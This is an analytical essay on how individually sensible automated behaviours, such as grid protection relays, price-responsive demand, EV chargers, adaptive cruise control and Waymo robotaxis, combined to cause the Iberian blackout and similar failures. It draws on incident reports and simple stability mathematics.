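A Spanish operating procedure, P.O. 7.4, required each conventional power station to meet a voltage-dependent target for reactive power at least 75% of the time. According to ENTSO-E, some did not, although they may have had exemptions. The procedure did not specify how fast stations had to respond, and it set no financial penalty for failing to. A station could also pass without helping when the grid needed it, because Red Eléctrica checked performance afterwards from samples taken every five minutes, and the final voltage rise and collapse took less than two minutes.

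At other plants, the panel found many protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some generators had thresholds below the permitted level, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. pv magazine reported that a significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their grid connection reached the specified threshold. This can happen unintentionally, as at Granada, where the relay measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer.

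Even the official incident scale was poorly suited to a blackout caused by overvoltage. Under the scale, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, so there was no overvoltage violation there, according to the panel's classification in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

The blackout is not a pure case of emergent failure, in which every part works as specified, because of the faulty settings. Correct settings would have delayed some trips and might have prevented the collapse, but the rules left little or no margin and did not require most renewable plants to respond to the voltage. An inspector could have approved every plant under the April 2025 rules without discovering that their combined behaviour was unstable.

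### The dispute over renewables

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The government and some experts denied that these factors had made the grid vulnerable to a blackout.

The large utilities blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Their association, Aelec, argued in June 2026 that Red Eléctrica ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large rotating machines such as those in gas and nuclear plants. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Aelec also accused the operator of failing to correct a known weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings.

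Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed conventional power stations, saying they had not absorbed reactive power as the rules required and as it had assumed when planning the day. It denied wrongdoing again after ENTSO-E's report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. One of its engineers sat on ENTSO-E's panel, but the panel also included regulators from twelve countries, and its two chairs came from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies that the blackout had not affected.

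Industry associations replied, in a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), that renewable plants had not been legally allowed to participate in voltage control at the time. EPRI adds that Spain had for years required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

All these parties have money or reputation at stake, and each can point to something the panel confirmed. In Albustami and Taha's model, the same plants survived the same disturbance once they controlled voltage, which suggests that a grid with this much solar power need not fail in this way. But the generation mix mattered under the rules then in force, because Spain relied on conventional machines for dynamic voltage control and few were running in the south. EPRI's map of the event shows one left there, with the next nearest 250 miles to the north. Either more conventional machines that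 controlled voltage as required or renewable plants with different settings would probably have made the grid safer that day.

### When the load disconnects

Large consumers of electricity protect themselves too. In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia made the voltage dip several times in quick succession. Data centres switched to their own backup supplies, which removed about 1,500 MW of load from the grid. Some of their equipment counts dips and, after three within a minute, stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. Switching to backup keeps the servers running, but it suddenly left the grid with more generation than it needed, and both frequency and voltage rose.

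No cascade followed, and the direction of the feedback helps explain why. The data centres disconnected because the voltage was low, and this raised the voltage, making others less likely to disconnect. In Spain, plants disconnected because the voltage was high, and this drove it higher. The two kinds of failure can still combine, since a large load that disconnects may push nearby generators towards their upper voltage limit. In a less stressed version of Albustami and Taha's model, 18 of 32 simulated load disconnections brought at least one plant to its relay's threshold.

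The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its standard PRC-029 requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected through specified disturbances, including one second at more than 10% above nominal voltage. The standard does not cover data centres, but in September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending how grid companies should study and connect large loads such as data centres. The companies had to report back but did not have to carry out the recommendations.

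PRC-029 also has a gap similar to the one at Granada. It applies to the voltage on the grid side of a plant's main transformer, but Albustami and colleagues point out that a relay on the other side can reach its threshold while the grid-side voltage is still within the required range.

### Warnings before and repairs since

Several of the panel's findings were available before April 2025. In July 2021, when faults in France cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of Europe, more than 1,000 MW of generation tripped on overvoltage. At a 2023 conference, a Red Eléctrica engineer presented counts of the hours of high voltage at substations and of the power plants tripped by overvoltage protection. Red Eléctrica already planned to start using renewable plants for voltage control in the last quarter of 2025. The panel also found the blackout's causes so similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern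 Europe that it began by amending two recommendations from the investigation of that incident. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

It would have been much harder to predict how these weaknesses would combine. Albustami and Taha's method can screen a grid for events that would start a cascade. Of 74 events in their stressed model, it flagged all 33 dangerous ones and 11 harmless ones. However, the method needs data on how each plant's relay is set and what voltage it measures, and in Spain many settings differed from the requirements. According to The Sun Malaysia, some operators could not explain why their plants had tripped, even afterwards, because they lacked the data.

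The final report makes 21 recommendations, by Digital Substation's count, and all are voluntary. They include having generators respond to voltage wherever possible, automating the switching of reactors, and keeping Spain's grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kV. The report also recommends that operators verify protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip, even on an ordinary day. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible.

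Spain has carried out part of this. Since 17 March 2026, renewable plants that pass a test have been able to follow Red Eléctrica's voltage instructions in real time. By the end of October, 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts that could provide this service had qualified (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*), although qualified plants do not all provide it continuously. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has also scheduled more gas plants to keep the voltage stable. This substitute is expensive, and its use has begun to fall as more renewable plants qualify.

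Progress on equipment and restoration is less certain. In July, Monforte (2026) reported in *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas* that Red Eléctrica had proposed spending another 607 million euros on controlling voltage and oscillations, and that the Spanish regulator, CNMC, had responded by criticising the company's failure to carry out investments it had already planned. In October the regulator warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring the grid after a blackout (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

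By early December, CNMC had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

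## How can automated decisions that are sensible one by one destabilise the whole?

The Iberian blackout spread through protective disconnection, and some of the relays involved had unsuitable settings. A system-of-systems can also become unstable when every device works properly and every owner acts sensibly. Customers who respond to electricity prices can make demand swing more widely. Chargers that wait for a cheap tariff can all start in the same second, and cars that adjust to the car in front can turn light braking into a traffic jam. All of these effects can occur with fixed rules, and the mathematics that describes them is fairly simple.

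### Demand that follows the price

Using prices to steer demand is a common plan for grids with a lot of wind and solar power. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf, 2024) gives it as an example of the growing dynamics found in several industries. The plan can fail if customers respond to a price that is already out of date.

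Suppose that customers choose their demand d for the next interval by looking at the last price p, and that the price rises with demand:

- d(t+1) = a − b·p(t)
- p(t) = c·d(t)

Here b is how much demand falls for each unit increase in price, and c is how much the price rises for each unit increase in demand. Putting the second equation into the first gives d(t+1) = a − bc·d(t). Demand can stay constant only at a/(1 + bc), and each step multiplies any deviation from that level by −bc.

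For example, suppose demand settles at 1,000 MW and the price at 40 euros per megawatt-hour. Each extra 100 MW raises the price by 4 euros, and customers use 20 MW less for each extra euro, so bc is 0.8. If demand is 100 MW too high, the price rises to 44 euros and demand falls to 80 MW below its settled level. The price is then too low, so demand rises again, but only to 64 MW above that level. If customers instead use 30 MW less for each extra euro, bc is 1.2 and each swing is larger than the one before.

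| Step | Deviation in MW, bc = 0.8 | Deviation in MW, bc = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 1 | −80 | −120 |
| 2 | +64 | +144 |
| 3 | −51 | −173 |
| 4 | +41 | +207 |
| 5 | −33 | −249 |
| 10 | +11 | +619 |

With a new price every five minutes, ten steps take 50 minutes. In practice, the growth would stop once all the flexible equipment was switching fully on and off. Every customer in the second case still has a good reason to use less when power is expensive, but because they all correct the same imbalance, their combined correction is too large.

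Real supply and demand curves are not straight lines. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) derives a more general condition using price elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. Its measure, θ*, is the largest absolute value, at any price, of the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity. The market is stable if θ* is below 1. In the example above, the absolute value of this ratio at the settled price is bc.

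The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. In one of the paper's examples, θ* is 2 and the market is still stable because some demand does not respond to the price. The paper also gives a limit on volatility when random shocks keep disturbing demand. The average change in supply from one step to the next, measured on a logarithmic scale, is at most C/(1 − θ*), where C depends only on the size of the shocks. Raising θ* from 0.8 to 0.95 makes this limit four times as high, although actual volatility may not reach it. These are mathematical results for a simplified market with no congested lines and no limits on generators.

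Ruling out this kind of instability requires showing that customers' combined response stays weak enough compared with that of supply. No customer can show this alone. The operator cannot easily do so either, because generators submit offers but customers in this market do not reveal how much they value electricity. Customers' response also grows as they buy batteries and automatic controls.

A rule could limit how much demand follows the real-time price. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small share of customers on real-time prices would not severely destabilise the system, because other customers' demand dilutes their response. However, such a limit gives up much of the flexibility the prices were supposed to provide.

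Another repair is to set the price from an average of recent demand. In the linear example, averaging the last two intervals raises the limit on bc from 1 to 2. But averaging helps less when supply and demand are curved. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, forecasts based on past demand could damp small deviations for values of θ* up to about 3, but above 1.05 the market did not recover from some starting points.

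### Gigawatt swings in the Netherlands

Dutch grid operators have reported what looks like the same feedback in a working grid. Companies that trade electricity in the Netherlands pay or receive money for any difference between their planned and actual exchange with the grid in each quarter of an hour. According to *Balancing markets*, by the national grid operator TenneT, these imbalance prices are published in real time, and companies may increase their own imbalance if this helps the grid and makes financial sense, which is called passive balancing. TenneT's *Balance delta* page shows how much balancing power it is using and at what price. The page updates every minute, with an unavoidable delay of a few minutes.

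In March 2025 the Dutch grid operators asked the regulator to slow these responses down. Their request, Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, includes measurements from one morning when the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between eight and ten o'clock. During those two hours, four large sites were switching on and off very quickly and simultaneously, which makes the weather an unlikely explanation. Typical swings within a quarter of an hour also grew, from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024.

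The operators say that fast equipment responds to a published surplus and turns it into a shortage before the operators' own reserves can adjust. When the next figures show a shortage, the equipment reverses. Two industry associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, accepted that the swings were a problem but said it was not clear who was causing them. The evidence for price feedback is therefore good but partly circumstantial.

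As its first remedy, TenneT increased the delay on the published figures to five minutes in December 2024. A longer delay usually makes feedback less stable, but TenneT expected companies to react less to older information. By February 2025 the swings were somewhat smaller, but still larger than TenneT could comfortably manage.

The proposed rule would limit how fast equipment may change its output or consumption in response to the published figures to 20% of capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for anything larger than 500 MW. TenneT chose 20% because that is the minimum speed of the reserves it activates. If companies respond faster than that, its reserves are always correcting an imbalance that has already changed.

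This rule slows each installation but does not limit their combined speed. Ten installations of 500 MW could still change the balance by 1,000 MW in one minute. The industry associations similarly objected that the swings will return as companies connect more solar, wind and storage. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, because it does not apply when a company is balancing its own portfolio, and it is hard to prove why a battery changed its output. Companies would have to modify their equipment and would lose some of the income from responding quickly.

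TenneT could stop publishing the figures, but it would then have to buy more balancing energy itself. A ban would not necessarily end passive balancing. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) found in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, a report for the Swedish research company Energiforsk, that companies react to imbalance prices even where the law prohibits it. They also found that passive balancing has benefits, because cheap equipment that cannot take part in the formal balancing market can respond before the operator activates expensive reserves.

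The operator can also weaken the response by changing how it calculates the price. Under what Tolstrup and colleagues call dual pricing, a company earns less for an imbalance that helps the grid than it would pay for one that harms it. This lowers b in the earlier equations. Averaging the prices of all the reserves in use, instead of taking the most expensive, lowers c. Both measures also reduce the reward for helping when the grid is short of power, so the operator would give up some useful flexibility in exchange for stability.

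### Devices that start together

Home chargers can cause the same kind of surge as the depots in the earlier examples, even when the price is fixed months in advance. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each all start at midnight, when a cheap tariff begins, they add 700 MW at once. On the example grid from the first section, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.15 hertz per second. The chargers need only accurate clocks and the same tariff for this to happen, without communicating or learning to coordinate.

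The simplest remedy is for each charger to wait a random time before it starts. If N chargers of power P have delays uniformly distributed between zero and D seconds, the load rises by NP/D per second on average. For 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each and a maximum delay of 600 seconds, this is about 1.2 MW per second. About 167 chargers start in a typical second, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the load rises smoothly.

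Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require most new home and workplace chargers to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds by default. It must be possible to raise this maximum remotely to 1,800 seconds. Drivers can cancel the delay when they need to charge immediately. The default delay inconveniences them very little, since it averages five minutes and a charging session often lasts for hours.

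The random delay makes the load rise more slowly, but it hardly reduces the peak. If every car needs two hours of charging, all 100,000 are still drawing power ten minutes after midnight, and the load is 700 MW. Likewise, a street with forty of these chargers needs 280 kW whether they start together or over ten minutes. Spreading the starts evenly over six hours would cut the national peak to about 233 MW, because only a third of the cars would be charging at any time. But some cars would still be charging at eight in the morning, and the tariff would have to stay low for eight hours.

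The right delay also depends on the number of chargers. With a million chargers, demand rises by almost 12 MW per second if the maximum delay is 600 seconds, and by almost 4 MW per second if it is 1,800 seconds. Keeping the increase to 1.2 MW per second would take a maximum delay of about 100 minutes. A charger's maker can test that the delay works, but its length has to be set by someone who knows the size of the whole fleet. The calculation also assumes that the delays are independent. If a software fault gave every charger of one popular brand the same "random" delay, those chargers would still all start at once when the delay ended.

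Measurements of power grids now show this kind of synchronisation. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Mystery of 60-Second Fluctuations in Power Grids Solved* reports that in 2026 a team led by Dirk Witthaut traced a brief rise in electricity demand every minute to regular power checks by large battery systems. According to Seyfferth (2026), in *60-Sekunden-Schwankungen im Stromnetz*, these are backup batteries that test themselves in the same second, which makes the grid's frequency dip. Each owner has good reason to run the self-test, but it would work just as well a few seconds earlier or later. The short dips are evidence of synchronisation, not of a dangerous failure.

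Responses to a common price can also overload a local network, because the price does not reflect local capacity. Gelderland Magazine's *Netcongestie* (2026) reports on research at a business park in Hengelo, in the Netherlands, where the same battery could relieve the network in one place but increase the load on transformers and the voltage swings in another. If several batteries charge because the national price is low, they can worsen a local shortage of capacity. Random delays of a few minutes would not prevent this, so the local operator needs a limit on the combined load, such as the allowances for depots on one street described earlier.

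### Cars that amplify braking

Adaptive cruise control automatically adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car in front. Each car may follow safely and comfortably, but a line of them can amplify a small disturbance. If each car changes its speed by 10% more than the car in front did, the twentieth car to react changes its speed by 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times the original amount, so a slowdown of 3 miles per hour at the front becomes one of about 20 miles per hour.

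A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car, and string unstable if they can grow. To check this, engineers treat a change in speed as a sum of slow and fast waves. At each frequency ω, they divide the size of the wave in one car's speed by its size in the speed of the car ahead. The result is the gain, |Γ(iω)|, where Γ is the transfer function. String stability requires |Γ(iω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency. A controller that damps quick changes can still fail this test by amplifying slow ones.

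A common model of adaptive cruise control has three main settings:

- k₁ is how strongly the car accelerates or brakes to correct its distance.
- k₂ is how strongly it responds to a difference in speed.
- t<sub>h</sub> is the time gap it tries to keep, in seconds.

If the sensors have no delay, the transfer function is

Γ(iω) = (k₁ + i·k₂ω) / (k₁ − ω² + i·(k₁t<sub>h</sub> + k₂)ω).

Comparing the sizes of the numerator and denominator shows that the gain never exceeds 1 if k₁t<sub>h</sub>² + 2k₂t<sub>h</sub> ≥ 2. A car therefore needs a long enough time gap, a strong enough response, or some of both. Sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet.

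Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers. In most of the tests, a single car with cruise control followed a leader through planned changes of speed, and they recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in total. They fitted the model, including sensor delay, to each car at its shortest and longest following distances. All seven cars were string unstable at both distances. Even without the delay, the fitted values put the left side of the condition above at about 0.3 to 0.9, well short of 2.

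The researchers then checked the result on the road with seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled leader. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour, and each car braked harder than the one in front. The last car fell below 25 miles per hour, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 miles per hour to 25, an average increase of about 23% per car.

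In a simulation of the same test, the last car slowed only to about 33 miles per hour, so the fitted model underestimated the slowdown. The simulations also showed large differences between car models. At its shortest following distance, one SUV's cruise control disengaged in any line of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback's stayed on in lines of up to fifteen. Some simulated lines ended in a collision, but the simulations left out the automatic emergency braking that real cars have.

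Other tests gave broadly similar results. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had already found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, although moderately long simulated lines of the car still damped some disturbances. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later found string instability in other makes during track tests. These results don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse overall, because human drivers also amplify disturbances and cause jams with no obvious origin. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues left the comparison with human drivers to future work.

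A regulator could ensure string stability with a rule on individual cars. If every car's gain is at most 1 at every frequency, the gain of a line of cars is also at most 1, whatever their number or order. A test with one leader and one follower is therefore enough, as long as the model describes the cars well. Chargers have no equivalent test, because a safe delay depends on how many other chargers there are.

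Meeting the rule with a longer gap would reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With its fitted responses, the sedan in the road test would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8, even with perfect sensors. At 56 miles per hour, allowing for the cars' length and the fixed part of the gap, this would cut a lane's capacity from about 2,700 cars an hour to about 1,200. The sedan was unstable even at its longest following setting, because its responses were also weaker at that setting. A stronger response to differences in speed would allow shorter gaps, but passengers would feel more abrupt braking, and the car would react more to sensor errors.

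Cars that exchange information by radio can respond to vehicles further ahead, and researchers have used this to demonstrate string stability without long gaps between cars. This approach requires a shared technical standard and enough equipped cars on the road. However, it may not be necessary to change every car. In an earlier experiment on a circular track, cited by Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, a single automated car eliminated the stop-and-go waves that human drivers had created.

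The same amplification occurs outside traffic. Adler and colleagues mention the bullwhip effect in manufacturing, in which a small change in customers' orders grows as it passes from shops to wholesalers to factories. Each company orders a little extra to avoid running out, so orders to the factory vary much more than customer demand.

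## Why did a power cut stop San Francisco's robotaxis?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on the affected streets. These cars can cross a dark junction by themselves, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm first. That evening the requests arrived faster than Waymo's remote staff could answer them, so cars were left waiting. Each was following a cautious rule, but together they obstructed junctions, buses and fire engines.

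According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The figure of 1,500 robotaxis appears to confuse stops with cars. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops in the outage area between noon and 11 pm, when 829 of its cars spent some time there. That is an average of almost two stops per car. A stop counts if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews retrieved the rest, which fits the authority's figure of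 63. Some of these cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption because it includes stops with other causes, such as congestion, and leaves out how long each stop lasted. The stops would total 53 vehicle-hours if each had lasted the minimum two minutes, but 266 if they had averaged ten minutes. Waymo at first withheld the count as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives still declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

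Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, fewer than one crossing in four would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. Most crossings therefore went as intended, but the stops still hindered the emergency services.

### The queue for remote help

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. When the software cannot determine whether to proceed, it sends a request to a remote employee, who advises the car but does not drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The car stays where it is until it receives an answer, which usually comes promptly.

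A short calculation shows how a backlog can form. Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it has for each car in operation, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose N cars each drive for T minutes between requests, and the staff can answer at most R requests a minute. If a car waits W minutes for each answer, it makes one request every T + W minutes, and the whole fleet makes N/(T + W) requests a minute. When the staff are fully busy, this rate must equal R, so

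W = N/R − T.

If the result is negative, the staff can keep up and waits are short. With 100 answers a minute, the formula gives:

| Cars | Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10 minutes | Very short | Few |
| 800 | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 600 |
| 1,500 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 500 |
| 1,500 | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 1,300 |

With 800 cars, the staff cope easily until the cars start to meet more dark signals, and then three-quarters of the fleet is waiting for help. Waymo described a similar pattern on the day, with few difficulties in the first hours and a backlog from about 5 pm. When each car needs help every two minutes, only 200 cars are moving at any moment, whether the fleet has 800 or 1,500, so a larger fleet makes the backlog worse without providing more transport.

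The real rates were probably much lower. More than 7,000 crossings between noon and 11 pm would average about 11 a minute, although the evening peak was presumably higher. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. To give 100 answers a minute, each of the 70 would have to answer a request every 42 seconds.

The formula also assumes that every answer frees a car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He also speculated that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Testing this would require Waymo's records of requests and answers.

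### Stopping as a fleet

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it enters what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Stopping is often sensible for a single car, because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over and other drivers can usually get past it.

The risk is greater when many cars stop at once, because they can block an ambulance's alternative route too. Suppose an ambulance has two possible routes, and stopped cars block each one 1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, both routes are blocked on one journey in 10,000. If a blackout raises the chance for each route to 20%, both are blocked on one journey in 25. A 20-fold increase in blockages on each route therefore makes the ambulance 400 times as likely to have no way through. These numbers are also invented, and they probably understate the problem, because cars that stop for the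 same reason tend to stop in the same part of the city.

The San Francisco stoppage was a common-cause failure because the cars ran the same software, met the same dark signals and relied on the same remote staff. Hundreds of cars shared those staff, and the blackout made many of them need help at the same time. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for the emergency services, who were trying to clear the streets. An engineer who assessed only one car could reasonably have treated remote help as a dependable fallback, since the staff normally answered quickly.

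Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry's standard definitions of driving automation, should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. The standard calls a system level 4 if it can reach such a condition without a human taking over, and level 3 if it relies on a human to do so. In Smith's view, a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A car waiting for confirmation has not ended its trip, so it is debatable whether Waymo's cars were in a minimal risk condition. A stricter definition would discourage developers from accepting a stop in the middle of a junction as a safe outcome, but it would not limit how many cars stop at once.

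William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and said the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to proceed without confirmation. This is plausible, but confirmation also reduces the risk of a bad decision at a junction. For example, if the software made a dangerous mistake at one dark signal in 10,000, there would be about an even chance of at least one such mistake in 7,000 unchecked crossings. Waymo had to weigh that risk against the harm of waiting, which depended on how many other cars were also waiting.

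### From the substation to the fire engines

The signals depended on electricity, and the cars depended on the signals, the remote staff and the mobile network that connected the cars to those staff. Smith noted that a complete loss of wireless communications would have left the cars without any remote help. Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections, so an outage that also disabled the mobile network could have been worse.

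Other dependencies made recovery harder. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the regional railway and the city's light-rail system had to curtail their services. Emergency crews needed clear roads, and the utility needed firefighters to reach its substation. A robotaxi blocked a crew on its way there, so the effects of the power cut hindered the people dealing with its cause. It is unclear whether this prolonged the outage.

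Waymo's filing and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article on the mayor's text messages, show who knew what during the day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals are dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its facilities have power cuts |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city and monitoring the outage |
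| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive texts the mayor that all the locations are clear, and then confirms the suspension |

Waymo had several hours' warning that the blackout was widespread, but it kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the backlog began. Its representatives said at the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The utility's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic, and the decision to continue trips, which made sense for a short outage, became worse as the outage went on.

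City officials could see the blocked streets but had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that her staff had called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said the problems had started almost immediately, whereas Waymo reported no notable difficulties in the first hours. The two accounts may describe different things, since the city was hearing about obstructions and Waymo was measuring how its cars handled signals. An hourly count of stops would help settle the question.

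Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports him, because Waymo could have withdrawn its cars sooner. But Waymo had also designed the software to wait for an answer. In its December account, the company acknowledged that it had adopted this procedure during early deployment and needed to adapt it to a larger fleet.

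The danger was foreseeable. Before Waymo received state approval for commercial service in August 2023, city officials had documented dozens of cases of autonomous vehicles stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Smith and his co-author Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that accounted for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended analysing how well transport systems would withstand emergencies.

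### Waymo's changes and two later disruptions

Waymo made two technical changes aimed at the backlog of requests to remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more information so that they send fewer requests. A Waymo director says that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at all about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert that warns staff when these requests suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner.

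In the earlier formula, marking a region increases T, the driving time between requests. If it raised T from two minutes to ten, a fleet of 800 would no longer have a backlog, but cars in a fleet of 1,500 would still wait five minutes on average. The alert helps Waymo reduce N, the number of cars in service, before the queue grows long. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond, so it is unclear how much R has improved.

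The regional marker could itself become a shared cause of failure. If someone marks an area where some signals still work, the cars there may make fewer checks at the junctions where a mistake could be dangerous. This is worth testing for, though nothing suggests it has happened.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. The gridlock was triggered by the crowd leaving the display, so better information about dark traffic signals would not have helped. As in the power cut, many cars met the same conditions at the same time, and those without charge could not have moved even if remote staff had answered at once.

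Heavy rain caused another disruption on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the only passable lanes. The stop was cautious, but other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round the car, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer reach support. Another passenger waited half an hour while three specialists tried to move her car remotely.

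Waymo said it had tracked the weather and reduced its fleet before this storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. It paused the service at about 11 am. The reports mention only a few stranded cars, far fewer than in December. Preparation may have limited the disruption, but the circumstances were too different for a fair comparison. The passengers' accounts suggest that remote help was still slow or hard to reach when several cars needed it.

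Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service before the next storm, from 4 am on 23 November, because forecasters expected severe rain and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The state had already barred its cars from freeways that month after separate incidents. An early pause prevents cars from getting stranded during a storm, but it also removes a transport service, which matters more as people come to depend on it. It is also possible only with advance warning, which operators don't have for a substation fire.

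### Crashes and disruption

Waymo's crash record is much better than its record in these emergencies. At the March hearing, the company said its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. In its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo made both comparisons itself, but the 82% difference would disappear only if it had overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

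This is a substantial safety benefit. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have about 1,080 over 270 million miles. An 82% reduction would leave about 194, almost 900 fewer. Fewer crashes also mean fewer lanes blocked by damaged cars. A fair assessment of disruption should count this in Waymo's favour, and should also include the obstruction that human drivers caused during the blackout.

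Crash rates per mile are still a poor measure of fleet-wide stoppages. A car standing at a dark junction adds no miles and usually causes no crash, and the 40-minute delay to an ambulance does not count as a crash. A yearly average also hides when events happen. A city could probably manage 1,600 stops spread over a year, or about four a day, but the same number in one evening can block fire engines, even though the yearly rate per mile is identical.

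There is also less evidence about the fleet than about individual cars. Cars collect crash evidence in parallel, but, as with the test hours for a whole city, running more cars at once doesn't provide more observations of the fleet. The 829 cars in the San Francisco outage together provide one observation of how the fleet behaves in a blackout. Another ten million ordinary miles would add very little to that evidence, but a drill in which hundreds of parked cars request help at once could show whether the remote staff can keep up.

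## What changes when the components use AI?

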